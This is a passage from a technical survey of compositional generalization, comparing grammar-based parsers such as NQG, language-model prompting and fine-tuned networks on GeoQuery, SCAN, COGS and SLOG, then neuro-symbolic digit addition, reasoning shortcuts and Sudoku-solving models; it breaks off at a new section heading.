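GeoQuery dates from 1996 and contains 880 questions that people wrote about the geography of the United States. Each comes with a query in FunQL, a small domain-specific language. The question "how many states are next to major rivers" becomes:

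`answer(count(intersection(state, next_to_2(intersection(major, river)))))`

By 2020, several specialized systems had reached 100% on SCAN, but hardly anyone had tested them on questions that people wrote. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) asked whether one parser could handle both new combinations and ordinary human wording. Their models are now several generations old, but the study is still useful because they measured separately how often their grammar gave an answer and how often that answer was right.

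They needed a version of GeoQuery in which the test queries combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. An atom is a single FunQL symbol, such as `longest` or `river`, and a compound is a symbol together with what it applies to, such as `longest(river)`. Compound divergence measures how differently compounds are distributed in the training and test data. If compound $k$ has a share $p_k$ in training and $q_k$ in the test, then

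$$D_C = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{0.1}\, q_k^{0.9}.$$

Identical distributions give 0, and distributions with no compound in common give 1. Because the exponent on $p_k$ is small, whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often. For example, a compound that makes up half of the test data adds 0.50 to the sum if it also makes up half of the training data, 0.34 if it makes up only 1% of the training data, and nothing if it is absent from it.

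To build the TMCD (target maximum compound divergence) split, Shaw and colleagues divided the question-query pairs at random into training and test halves, then swapped pairs between them as long as this increased the compound divergence. Every atom had to appear at least once in the training half. "Target" refers to the queries, since only their structure is known; no grammar generated the questions. The divergence reached 0.19, compared with 0.03 for GeoQuery's standard split.

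### Learning a grammar by compression

NQG, the grammar-based half of their system, learns rules that build a question and its query in parallel. One of its SCAN rules pairs "$X_1$ after $X_2$" with "$X_2\,X_1$", which puts the actions in the right order. The algorithm learns these rules from the training examples, starting with one rule per example that pairs the complete question with the complete query. It also adds a rule for any word or phrase that appears unchanged on both sides, such as "state" and `state`. This initial grammar fits the training data perfectly but doesn't generalize to new questions.

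The algorithm then looks for a general rule that would make existing rules unnecessary. Suppose the grammar contains one rule pairing "largest state" with `largest(state)` and another pairing "largest city" with `largest(city)`. A new rule that pairs "largest $X$" with `largest(X)` can produce both, so the two specific rules can go. To decide whether such a swap is worthwhile, Shaw and colleagues use the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the grammar that allows the shortest total description of the grammar and the data. For a set of rules $R$, they minimize

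$$L(R) = l_N C_N + l_T C_T - \sum_{(x,y)} \log_2 \frac{|Z_{x,y}|}{|Z_{x,*}|}.$$

$C_T$ is the number of words and query symbols in the rules, and $C_N$ is the number of placeholders. For GeoQuery, each word or symbol takes 8 bits ($l_T$) and each placeholder takes 1 bit ($l_N$). If parentheses count as symbols, the two specific rules in the example take 48 bits each and the general rule takes 34, so replacing the two specific rules with the general one saves 62 bits.

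The last term penalizes rules that are too loose. $Z_{x,*}$ is the set of all ways to derive some query from question $x$, and $Z_{x,y}$ is the set of those that give the right query $y$. If a question has one derivation, which is correct, and a new rule adds a second that gives a wrong query, the fraction falls to one half and the description grows by 1 bit. At each step the algorithm adds the rule that shortens the description most, as long as the grammar can still derive every training example, and it stops when no rule would make the description shorter.

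A question may still have several derivations, so a neural network has to choose among them. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns the words into numerical representations. A small network on top of it scores each use of a rule on a particular stretch of the question. The score $s(z,x)$ of a derivation $z$ is the sum of these scores, and its probability is

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(z,x)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{s(z',x)}},$$

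where the sum runs over all derivations of the question. Training raises the total probability of the derivations that give the right query. In use, the parser outputs the query from the highest-scoring derivation. If the rules cannot derive the question at all, it outputs nothing.

The hybrid model, NQG-T5, returns NQG's query when NQG produces one and T5's query otherwise. Shaw and colleagues trained NQG and T5 separately.

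### High precision, low coverage

| Test | T5-Base (%) | NQG alone (%) | Hybrid (%) | NQG coverage (%) | NQG precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 14.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GeoQuery, standard | 92.9 | 76.8 | 92.9 | 80.2 | 95.7 |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 87.0 | 61.9 | 88.8 | 64.5 | 95.8 |
| GeoQuery, length | 39.1 | 37.4 | 52.2 | 43.3 | 86.4 |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 54.3 | 41.1 | 56.6 | 43.7 | 94.1 |
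| Spider, random | 82.0 | 1.3 | 81.8 | 1.5 | 87.5 |
| Spider, TMCD | 60.9 | 0.5 | 60.8 | 0.6 | 85.7 |

On SCAN's longer commands, the grammar got every command right, while T5 nearly always failed. T5's outputs on the length splits were rarely longer than the longest output in training. The 3-billion-parameter T5 did even worse on SCAN than the 220-million-parameter version, with 3.3% accuracy.

On GeoQuery, NQG alone lost to T5 on every split, familiar or not, so no mix of questions would favor it. Its low accuracy hides two very different numbers. Coverage is the share of questions for which it gives any query, and precision is the share of those queries that are correct. Counting a missing query as an error,

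$$\text{accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{precision}.$$

On the TMCD split, the grammar was right 94.1% of the time when it applied, but it applied to only 43.7% of the questions, so it was right on 41.1% of all questions.

The size of NQG's grammar is a good indication of its coverage. NQG reduced 16,727 SCAN examples to 21 rules, almost exactly the number that generated the data. It reduced 600 GeoQuery examples to 234 rules, because people word the same request in many ways and a rule applies only where its exact words occur. On Spider, which pairs questions about many databases with queries in SQL, the standard database language, NQG induced 4,155 rules from 3,282 examples. A single phrase in a question often affects several distant parts of an SQL query, and most of the induced rules only replaced a name or value with a placeholder. A perfect score on SCAN therefore shows that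 NQG can recover a grammar when the data have one, a test that favors grammar-based parsers. Even among neural systems, success on SCAN did not predict success on GeoQuery. CGPS, a specialized network, scored 6 points higher than T5 on SCAN's length split but 30 points lower on GeoQuery's.

T5 has the opposite weakness. It always produces an output, but on new combinations it often writes a familiar pattern. For the question about states next to major rivers, it produced `intersection(major, intersection(river, m0))`, where `m0` stands for a place that isn't in the question. In the training queries, `intersection` followed `major` 28 times and `river` never did.

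### What the fallback gains

The hybrid scored at least as high as T5 on every SCAN and GeoQuery split and lost no more than 0.2 points on Spider. When the grammar produces no parse for a question, the hybrid uses T5 instead, which prevents almost all of the in-domain loss in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' parser had no such fallback and produced a wrong program when a question contained an unknown phrase.

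The hybrid's gain over T5 is

$$\text{coverage} \times (\text{NQG's precision} - \text{T5's accuracy on the same questions}).$$

On the TMCD split, the hybrid gained only 2.3 points. Solving for the last term shows that T5 was right on about 89% of the questions that the grammar covered, and on little more than a quarter of the rest. NQG's 94% precision should therefore be compared with that 89% rather than with T5's overall 54%. The grammar mostly covers questions that are easy for both systems. On the length split, T5 got only about 56% of the covered questions right, so the hybrid gained 13.1 points.

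A fallback cannot improve results on questions outside the grammar, but a grammar can also produce training data. In *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021) built CSL, a successor to NQG that assigns probabilities to rules and can therefore generate new question-query pairs. They sampled 100,000 of these pairs and fine-tuned T5 on them together with the original data. The table uses new versions of the template and TMCD splits. The new TMCD versions were easier for T5, which scored 69.2% on them, compared with 54.3% on the old ones.

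| GeoQuery split | Share covered by CSL (%) | CSL on covered questions (%) | T5: covered, not covered (%) | T5 with generated data: covered, not covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New query templates | 61.0 | 96.6 | 93.1, 71.6 | 97.1, 76.9 |
| TMCD | 44.3 | 90.3 | 88.4, 53.8 | 93.9, 59.9 |
| Length | 29.0 | 91.6 | 51.2, 35.4 | 83.6, 61.3 |

On the length split, T5's accuracy rose by 26 points on questions that the grammar could not parse. Its overall accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 51.7% for a hybrid that fell back on ordinary T5. It also did slightly better on the standard split, at 93.3% instead of 92.9%. The grammar is not used after training, so the resulting system is end-to-end. A network can therefore learn from examples at least part of what a grammar contributes.

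The generated data did slightly lower accuracy on ordinary requests in SMCalFlow-CS, a set of requests to a virtual assistant. Its training data covers calendar requests and questions about an organization's staff, with only a few examples that combine the two, such as "create an event with my manager". With eight combined examples in training, adding the generated data raised accuracy on combined requests from 34.7% to 51.6% and lowered it on ordinary requests from 84.7% to 83.5%. The model trained with the generated data is therefore more accurate overall when more than about 7% of requests are combined. Qiu and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining errors on ordinary requests are due to ambiguity in those requests.

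### Breaking the question into parts

Large language models changed the comparison because people could describe a procedure in a prompt instead of building it into a parser. In least-to-most prompting, the model first divides a problem into smaller ones and then solves them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. For the SCAN command "look around right thrice and walk twice", the smaller problems are "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". This method reached 99.7% accuracy on SCAN by 2022 with only 14 worked examples of translation in the prompt.

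SCAN phrases are easy to separate because they have the same translation wherever they occur. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to CFQ, where the translation of a phrase depends on its surroundings. CFQ consists of machine-generated questions, such as "What was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed", paired with queries for a database of facts. Its three test splits maximize compound divergence. Drozdov and colleagues used a series of prompts to have Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, identify clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases. A matching procedure then picked between 4 and 35 training examples that resembled parts of the question. Codex translated a series of simpler questions before the full one.

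The method averaged 95.0% on CFQ, drawing its examples from 1% of the training data. Fine-tuned T5 with 3 billion parameters had scored 49.5%, and LeAR, a specialized system that learns how phrases combine, 90.9%. On a sample of 500 questions, Codex scored 80.8% with ordinary examples and 94.4% when it decomposed each question and worked through the parts. Much of the improvement over T5 therefore came from the model itself, and decomposition removed most of the remaining errors.

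This system is hard to classify as either neuro-symbolic or end-to-end. A network carries out every step of the translation, but the researchers chose the steps, wrote the examples for them and designed the matching procedure. The system's knowledge of grammar came partly from people and partly from pretraining, whereas NQG had extracted that knowledge from data.

### The language of the query

A language model's performance also depends on the query language, as with the redesigned programs about photographs. Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing*, gave GPT-3.5 ten GeoQuery examples and asked it to write either FunQL or Python. In some conditions, the prompt also described the available objects and operations. Long, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval*, kept FunQL and trained a separate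 network to choose helpful examples for each question.

| System | Standard (%) | TMCD (%) | Length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, fine-tuned | 92.9 | 69.2 | 41.8 |
| T5-Base, also trained on generated data | 93.3 | 74.9 | 67.8 |
| GPT-3.5, FunQL, ten examples | 37.6 | 43.5 | 31.0 |
| GPT-3.5, FunQL with description | 61.0 | 52.5 | 39.4 |
| GPT-3.5, Python with description | 84.4 | 84.9 | 80.7 |
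| GPT-3.5, FunQL, selected examples | 78.2 | 44.2 to 59.1 | 33.0 |

When the model writes queries in Python and is given a description, it is almost as accurate on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones. Python helps because the model can use ordinary functions such as `max`, whose meaning it learned in pretraining, instead of learning an operator like `largest` from a few examples. Python's popularity is apparently not the reason, since Scala, a much rarer language, worked about as well.

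Compared with the augmented T5, GPT-3.5 writing Python is 9 points worse on the standard split, 10 points better on TMCD and 13 points better on length. This pattern is usually attributed to neuro-symbolic systems, but here the cause is probably that a model given ten examples has little opportunity to adapt to the standard training set, so the standard split's questions are hardly more familiar to it than the others. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because Bogin and colleagues counted a query as right if it returned the right answer, while for the T5 results the query itself had to match. Shaw and colleagues found that the more lenient measure added 2.1 points for NQG-T5 on the standard split.

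Fine-tuning a larger network on the benchmark does not have the same effect. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). After ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored 11.9% and 18.4% on SCAN's length split, close to T5's earlier result. Fu and Liu then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces eight outputs for each training input and training makes the better ones more likely. The best scores rose to 23.4% and 22.7%. On GeoQuery's length split, the best scores were 46.2% and 33.8%.

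These models got most of each command right. For Llama, an average of about 92% of the positions in each output followed the correct pattern, but only 23% of outputs were entirely correct. Sampling ten outputs instead of one raised the chance of a fully correct result to just 24%. Both models date from 2024 and are small by present standards, so their scores don't show the limit of what networks can do. But the procedure mattered more than the size of the network on this kind of task, since the same test was easy for NQG's 21 rules and for a language model that worked through the command in parts.

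### New sentence structures

COGS, published in 2020, tests how well a parser translates English sentences into logical formulas. For example, "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes a formula in which the hedgehog is the agent of the eating and the cake is the thing eaten. The test has 21 kinds of unfamiliar sentence, of which 18 use a known word in a new way within a known structure and 3 need a new structure. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) reports that T5 scored 97% on the new uses of words and 0%, 0% and 9% on the new structures. T5 still scored 83% overall because most of the test covers new uses of words.

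Two methods described above nearly solved COGS. T5 trained on CSL's generated examples reached 99.5% accuracy, and Drozdov and colleagues' decomposing prompts reached 99.2%. Researchers who wanted a harder test of structure moved to SLOG, a 2023 successor with 17 kinds of structural change.

The best grammar-based results on SLOG come from systems that label every word with a type and then combine the types by fixed rules. Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, used types that include word order. In "Emma chased the cat", the verb has the type `(S\NP)/NP`, meaning it needs a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to make a sentence. A fixed algorithm combines neighboring types, and a second fixed procedure extracts who did what to whom. The only trained part is a 30,000-parameter labeler on top of a frozen language model, and training takes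 eight minutes. AM-Parser, the strongest earlier system, works similarly, but its rules ignore direction.

| SLOG test | T5 (%) | LLaMA (%) | AM-Parser (%) | Wei, with BERT (%) | Wei, with DeBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That" clauses nested 5 to 12 deep | 5.3 | 12.1 | 100 | 17.7 | 64.8 |
| Prepositional phrases nested 5 to 12 deep | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100 | 94.3 | 97.8 |
| Prepositional phrase attached to the subject | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
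| Question about what someone gave | 98.5 | 8.6 | 29.4 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| Relative clause about a recipient | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| All 17 tests | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 | 75.9 | 90.7 |

The grammar-based parsers are far more accurate overall, but their fixed rules do not prevent every failure. AM-Parser scored zero on structures its rules could not express. Wei's parser has suitable rules for nested "that" clauses, but with BERT it got fewer than a fifth of the deepest ones right because it assigned the wrong labels. Replacing BERT with DeBERTa, a stronger language model, raised this to 65%.

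The 50-point lead over T5 and LLaMA also needs qualifying, because their scores date from 2023 and Wei chose the parser's 26 types to fit COGS and SLOG. Four of those types are for relative clauses and questions, so the parser had types for the test's new structures from the start. The notation also affects the comparison. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) found that, with variable-free formulas, AM-Parser was less accurate than neural sequence models on most groups of structures, though almost perfect on deep nesting.

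A system can learn the combination rules from data, but gaps in generalization then return. In *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026), Wei replaced hand-written rules with a small network that repeatedly updates each word's representation from its two neighbors. It scored 67.3% overall and 100% on 11 of the 17 tests. Nearly all its failures were total. It got none of 953 sentences like "A cake that Liam found was investigated by the cat" right. In these, a relative clause modifies the main subject, whereas in training every such modifier came after the verb. On another test, its score of 41.4% was an average of six sentence patterns at 100% and four at 0%. A benchmark average can therefore look like partial skill when a system handles some structures perfectly and others not at all.

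Deep nesting still causes errors in general language models that work without a parser. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) gave models a new grammar in the prompt and asked them to use it for robot instructions. The outputs usually followed the grammar's syntax, but their meaning went wrong as the instructions became more deeply nested. The instructions came from templates, so ordinary ambiguity did not contribute to these errors.

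On real text with familiar structures, a general model can do without a specialized design. *Evaluation of Finetuned LLMs in AMR Parsing* (2025) tested models that translate sentences into graphs of their meaning. Fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2 reached an F1 score of 0.804, about the same as leading specialized parsers. (F1 combines the share of predicted relations that are right with the share of correct relations that the model finds.)

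## Adding handwritten digits with symbols learned from the answers

Many neuro-symbolic systems need labeled objects or correct queries for training, and both are expensive to collect. A system can sometimes learn its symbols from the final answers alone. The standard test of this is digit addition, which dates from the first version of DeepProbLog in 2018. The input is two images from MNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits, and the label is the sum of the two digits. The individual digits are unlabeled, so the system has to learn to recognize them using only the sums.

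### Learning to read from sums

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, give the example of an image of a 3 and an image of a 5, with the label 8. A neural recognizer assigns each image a probability for each of the ten digits. A logic layer, which contains the rule for addition, then adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that make 8:

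$$P(\text{sum}=8)=\sum_{a+b=8} p_1(a)\,p_2(b).$$

Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, from 0 + 8 to 8 + 0. Training minimizes $-\log P$, so the optimizer adjusts the recognizer to put more probability on these pairs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recognizer assigns the first image equal probabilities of being a 3 or a 4, and the second a probability of 0.6 of being a 5 and 0.4 of being a 4. If the label is 8, the possible pairs are 3 + 5, with a probability of 0.30, and 4 + 4, with 0.20, for a total of 0.50. Raising $p_1(3)$ increases this total at a rate of 0.6, and raising $p_1(4)$ at a rate of only 0.4, so training favors the correct reading, 3. The label completely rules out reading the first image as a 9.

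One sum rarely determines which digit an image shows, but many sums together do. A sum of 0 means that both digits are 0, and a sum of 18 means that both are 9. Once the recognizer can identify zeros, the sum of any pair containing a zero identifies the other digit. If the training data contain every pair of digits, only the correct reading of all ten digits fits all the sums.

### Longer numbers and taller towers

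DeepProbLog is given the rules of addition. NTOC, the system presented in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), has to find the rules as well. Marra and colleagues cite NTOC as evidence of generalization to longer problems.

NTOC first trains its recognizer on 100 labeled digits, then alternates between two steps. In the first, it searches for rules that fit the recognizer's current readings and the known answers. The search starts with a formula that allows every combination of symbols and answers, splits it into narrower cases, and deletes the cases that almost no training example supports. It stops when further deletions would contradict too much of the data. In the second step, NTOC uses the known answers to train the recognizer through these rules, as in the 3 + 5 example, and adjusts the weight of each rule. The improved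 readings lead to better rules in the next search, which improve the readings further.

Liu and colleagues trained on three-digit numbers and tested on longer ones. They compared NTOC with two end-to-end networks that process a sequence step by step, an LSTM and a DNC. The DNC also has an external memory. They included DeepProbLog, which received the correct rules, as an intended upper bound. Every system read the images column by column, starting with the ones column.

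They ran the same comparison on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Handwritten digits represented the disks, with larger digits for larger disks. The recognizer only has to compare the top disks on each pair of pegs, which works for any number of disks.

| Test | LSTM (%) | DNC (%) | NTOC, rules learned (%) | DeepProbLog, rules given (%) |
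|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 5 digits | 81.6 | 87.6 | 91.2 | 89.7 |
| Addition, 10 digits | 61.1 | 74.8 | 82.9 | 80.9 |
| Addition, 20 digits | 35.1 | 57.1 | 68.6 | Timed out |
| Addition, 20 digits, images from training | 60.7 | 73.3 | 91.9 | Timed out |
| Hanoi, from 5 disks to 7 or 9 | 79.3 | 66.7 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Hanoi, from 3 moves to 5 | 91.1 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 96.7 |
| Hanoi, more disks and more moves | 73.6 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 88.4 |

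NTOC beat both networks on every test, by 11.5 points on twenty-digit numbers and by 6.8 points on taller towers. When only the number of moves grew, its lead over the DNC was a negligible 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues reported no scores on three-digit numbers or five-disk towers, so the results show an out-of-domain gain but not whether it came with an in-domain loss, and we cannot calculate a break-even share. The LSTM and the DNC are old designs, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

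*Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) describes a later system that learns both the rules and the recognizer without labeled digits. It begins with an empty list of rules and a random network. In each generation, the program copies the current system, adds or simplifies a rule in some of the copies, trains all the networks, and keeps one of the copies that improved most. Over 150 runs with 30 hidden sets of rules, the median accuracy was close to 100%. An end-to-end network reached similar accuracy with much less computing time.

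### Small errors multiply

NTOC's accuracy fell from 91% on five-digit numbers to 69% on twenty-digit numbers, and the recognizer is the main cause. Adding two $N$-digit numbers requires reading $2N$ images. If the recognizer reads each image correctly with probability $r$, and its errors are independent, it reads all of them correctly with probability

$$r^{2N}.$$

With 99% accuracy per digit and a perfect addition rule, the system gets $0.99^2$, or 98%, of one-digit sums right, but only $0.99^{30}$, or 74%, of fifteen-digit sums. The true figures are slightly higher because two errors occasionally cancel, as when the system reads 3 + 5 as 4 + 4. To get 98% of fifteen-digit sums right, the recognizer would have to misread only about one digit in 1,500.

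Solving the formula for accuracy per image, using NTOC's scores, gives about 99.1% at all three lengths. A recognizer with a constant error rate would therefore be expected to show the same decline. On images the recognizer had seen in training, the same calculation gives 99.8% per image, and accuracy on twenty-digit numbers rises to 91.9%.

The DNC's scores also imply a nearly constant accuracy of about 98.6% per image. This end-to-end network apparently learned a way of adding that also worked on longer numbers, probably helped by receiving the digits in columns. Most of NTOC's 11.5-point lead at twenty digits comes from a half-point difference in accuracy per image, compounded over 40 images. The LSTM's implied accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.4%, so it lost some of its ability to add as the numbers got longer.

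*A-NeSI* (2022) compares the formula with real systems trained and tested on numbers of the same length. The A-NeSI method is neuro-symbolic and applies the exact addition rule to its readings of the digits.

| Digits per number | Formula, 99% per digit (%) | A-NeSI (%) | Network without the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 96.1 | 96.0 | 84.4 |
| 4 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 0.8 |
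| 15 | 74.0 | 75.9 | 0.0 |

The neuro-symbolic system loses no in-domain accuracy at any length, since all these scores are in-domain by the usual definition. That definition is misleading here because, for fifteen-digit numbers, the training set has 2,000 of about two quadrillion possible sums, so practically every test sum is a new combination of digits. The rule makes an enormous difference when the training data cannot cover all the combinations, but little difference when they do.

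The accuracy of later methods is still close to what the formula predicts. The best system compared in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) got 79.0% of fifteen-digit sums right, which implies 99.2% accuracy per image.

Training also takes more computation when the numbers are long. There are 100 ways to read two one-digit numbers but $10^{30}$ ways to read two fifteen-digit ones, and a naive logic layer must evaluate all of them. This is why DeepProbLog timed out. A-NeSI trains a second network to estimate the result of the calculation. *DPNL* (2026) describes a search that skips irrelevant readings. With limited training time, its exact version reached 83% on four-digit numbers but timed out on eight-digit ones. Only its approximate versions could handle eight digits.

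### Right answers from wrong symbols

A recognizer that reads 3 + 5 as 4 + 4 gets the right sum from the wrong digits. Bembenek and Murray call such a system "output correct" but not "symbol correct". The system can settle permanently on a reasoning shortcut, which is a wrong assignment of meanings to symbols that still yields the right final answers in training.

Marra and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the system sees three images and, instead of a known sum, gets only the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule every time by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. No amount of data of the same kind would reveal the error.

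Under some rules, two readings of the symbols fit the answers equally well. Bembenek and Murray use the example of two handwritten bits with the label "same" or "different". A system that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gives the right answer. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), all three kinds of model tested on such a rule averaged 50% accuracy on the bits themselves, which suggests that training does not favor the correct reading. One of the three was a plain neural network, so the problem is not unique to neuro-symbolic systems. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts in general to symmetries like this one, in which symbols can be exchanged without breaking any rule.

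Marra and colleagues discuss a driving example that shows why this matters. A car must stop for both red lights and pedestrians, so the system can represent pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. But suppose someone reuses its symbols in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. Even with the right new rules, the vehicle would treat a pedestrian in the road as a red light and drive on.

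*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes MNIST-Half, a small version of digit addition that uses only the digits 0 to 4 and four training sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the meanings of 0 and 1. The other two have three solutions, and only one is correct. In one of the wrong solutions, the system reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2, and 4 as 3.

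| Images | Correct answer | Answer with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 (training) | 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 2 + 4 (training) | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 3 + 4 (new sum) | 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 4 − 2 (new rule) | 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 |

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* reports that a recognizer trained with the semantic loss, the $-\log P$ of the 3 + 5 example, got 99.6% of familiar sums right but read only 42.9% of the digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% on new sums of the same five digits. DeepProbLog scored 98.2% on familiar sums and 5.8% on new ones. Both used a perfect addition rule throughout. An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the failure, because its sums come from the same four combinations.

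### Pinning down the meanings

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave an early systematic account of shortcuts and concluded that they are hard to deal with. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), changing the architecture is not enough by itself to avoid them, and the system needs more information about what its symbols mean.

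Training on more varied sums can help a model read the digits correctly. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, started with the four sums of MNIST-Half and added others. With only those four, their own method, which turns the rules into a matrix, read 41.1% of the digits correctly. Zeros and ones make up about that share of the test images, so it was probably misreading nearly every 2, 3 and 4. Adding 0 + 2 = 2, 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 raised its accuracy to 99.5%.

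With just the first of these additions, 0 + 2 = 2, the matrix method reached only 68.3%, and one version of a rival system, NeurASP, stayed at 41.1%. In theory, that sum should have been enough. If the system reads 0 correctly, the sum determines the meaning of 2, and the original sums then determine 3 and 4. Training can therefore get stuck on a shortcut even when the data rule it out.

DeepProbLog scored 0.2% in all these tests, however many sums Takemura and Inoue added. This looks like a failure of training rather than a shortcut, because any system that gets 0 + 0 = 0 right must read zeros correctly, and zeros make up about 19% of the test images. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* reports that DeepProbLog read 42.8% of the digits correctly with the original four sums. The 0.2% is therefore weak evidence that the matrix method is less prone to shortcuts than DeepProbLog.

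Takemura and Inoue also tested whether systems would avoid a rule instead of learning from it. They withheld the labels of all the sixes and supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. Four systems, including DeepProbLog, satisfied the rule almost every time by learning not to call the upside-down images nines, but they recognized none of the sixes. The matrix method recognized 92.3% of the sixes, and another system, DeepStochLog, recognized 97.7%. On a second collection of digits, the figures were only 42.4% and 56.6%.

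A few labeled examples are often a cheaper remedy. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used one labeled image per digit as a prototype. Their network turns each image into a point $z$, and the probability of digit $c$ depends on the distance between this point and the digit's prototype $m_c$:

$$p(c \mid x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert z-m_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert z-m_{c'}\rVert^2}}.$$

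When the model trains on the sums, its digit labels then have to fit both the arithmetic and the images' similarity to the prototypes. The model can't easily label an image as a 3 if the image lies close to the prototype for 2.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested prototypes on MNIST-EvenOdd, a harder set of sums that contains only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs and allows 49 different shortcuts. Prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for reading digits from 0.04 to 0.96. Pretraining an ordinary recognizer on the same labeled images, plus over 150 altered copies, raised it to only 0.55. Labeling every 4 and 9 in the training data gave a score of 0.01, but also penalizing the recognizer for using too few of the digits raised the score to 0.96.

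The gain was much smaller on real driving images. The task, BDD-OIA, is to predict what a car may do from a dashboard camera image, using 21 concepts such as "red light" and "person". With 126 labeled images, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.08 to 0.16. Some concepts are rare, with a person as an obstacle in only 0.7% of the training images, and the labels are inconsistent. For instance, annotators labeled pedestrians as present when the car stopped for them, but not when it stopped for a red light while pedestrians were crossing. A system cannot learn from such labels to distinguish pedestrians being present from the car stopping for them. A pretrained recognizer may supply better concept meanings, but it can also introduce other mismatches.

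When the training data doesn't determine a symbol's meaning, a system can still indicate its uncertainty. The method in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* is meant to represent all the readings that fit the training sums instead of just one. On MNIST-Half, its best version got 28.3% of new sums right, compared with 5.8% for DeepProbLog. The larger improvement was in how closely its confidence in a digit matched its actual accuracy. On familiar images, the average gap was 4.6 points, compared with 69.4 for DeepProbLog. On the new sums of MNIST-EvenOdd, the method's accuracy was still about zero. A user could learn from its low confidence that the symbols were unreliable, but would have to get the correct meanings elsewhere.

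### When correct symbols are not enough

Shahid and Rothe's experiment separates reading symbols from reasoning with them. They trained neuro-symbolic models on pictures of number puzzles such as Sudoku. The baseline produces a finished solution from the picture in one step. Their model, the Iterative Logic Tensor Network (iLTN), keeps a table of probabilities for the contents of each cell. It repeatedly adjusts the table to satisfy the rules better, and its training compares the table with the correct solution after every step.

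Both models read about 95% of the training digits correctly, but the iLTN did much better on unfamiliar puzzles. It solved 36% of the hard puzzles that required new combinations of familiar rules, while the baseline solved 4%. When Shahid and Rothe added arithmetic rules absent from training, the iLTN scored 52% and the baseline 22%.

The third test used digits that neither model had seen in training. Neither could identify them, but the iLTN solved 31 of 50 puzzles and the baseline solved 4. The iLTN represented the new digits as separate clusters, which is enough to apply the rule that all the digits in a row must differ, because that rule depends only on whether two symbols are the same. Adding the digits would require identifying them correctly.

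Shahid and Rothe conclude that generalization needs its own training objective. The results support this only in part, because the two models differ in design as well as in objective. The baseline must solve each puzzle in a single step, even though a puzzle may need a long chain of deductions, so it might have failed with any objective. A third model, which is more informative, had the iLTN's design but received the correct symbols instead of a picture. It solved an average of 8 fewer puzzles out of 50 than the full iLTN. Shahid and Rothe suspect that learning from imperfect readings made the full model's reasoning more robust.

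These models approximate logic with continuous numbers and learn part of the reasoning, instead of applying an exact rule as in the addition task. Their reasoning can therefore fail on unfamiliar problems, just as a recognizer can. An ordinary Sudoku solver needs no training and handles long chains of deductions, but only if it gets the right clues. A recognizer with 95% accuracy per digit would read all the clues in a 30-clue puzzle correctly only about 21% of the time.

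## Using a pretrained model to supply the symbols

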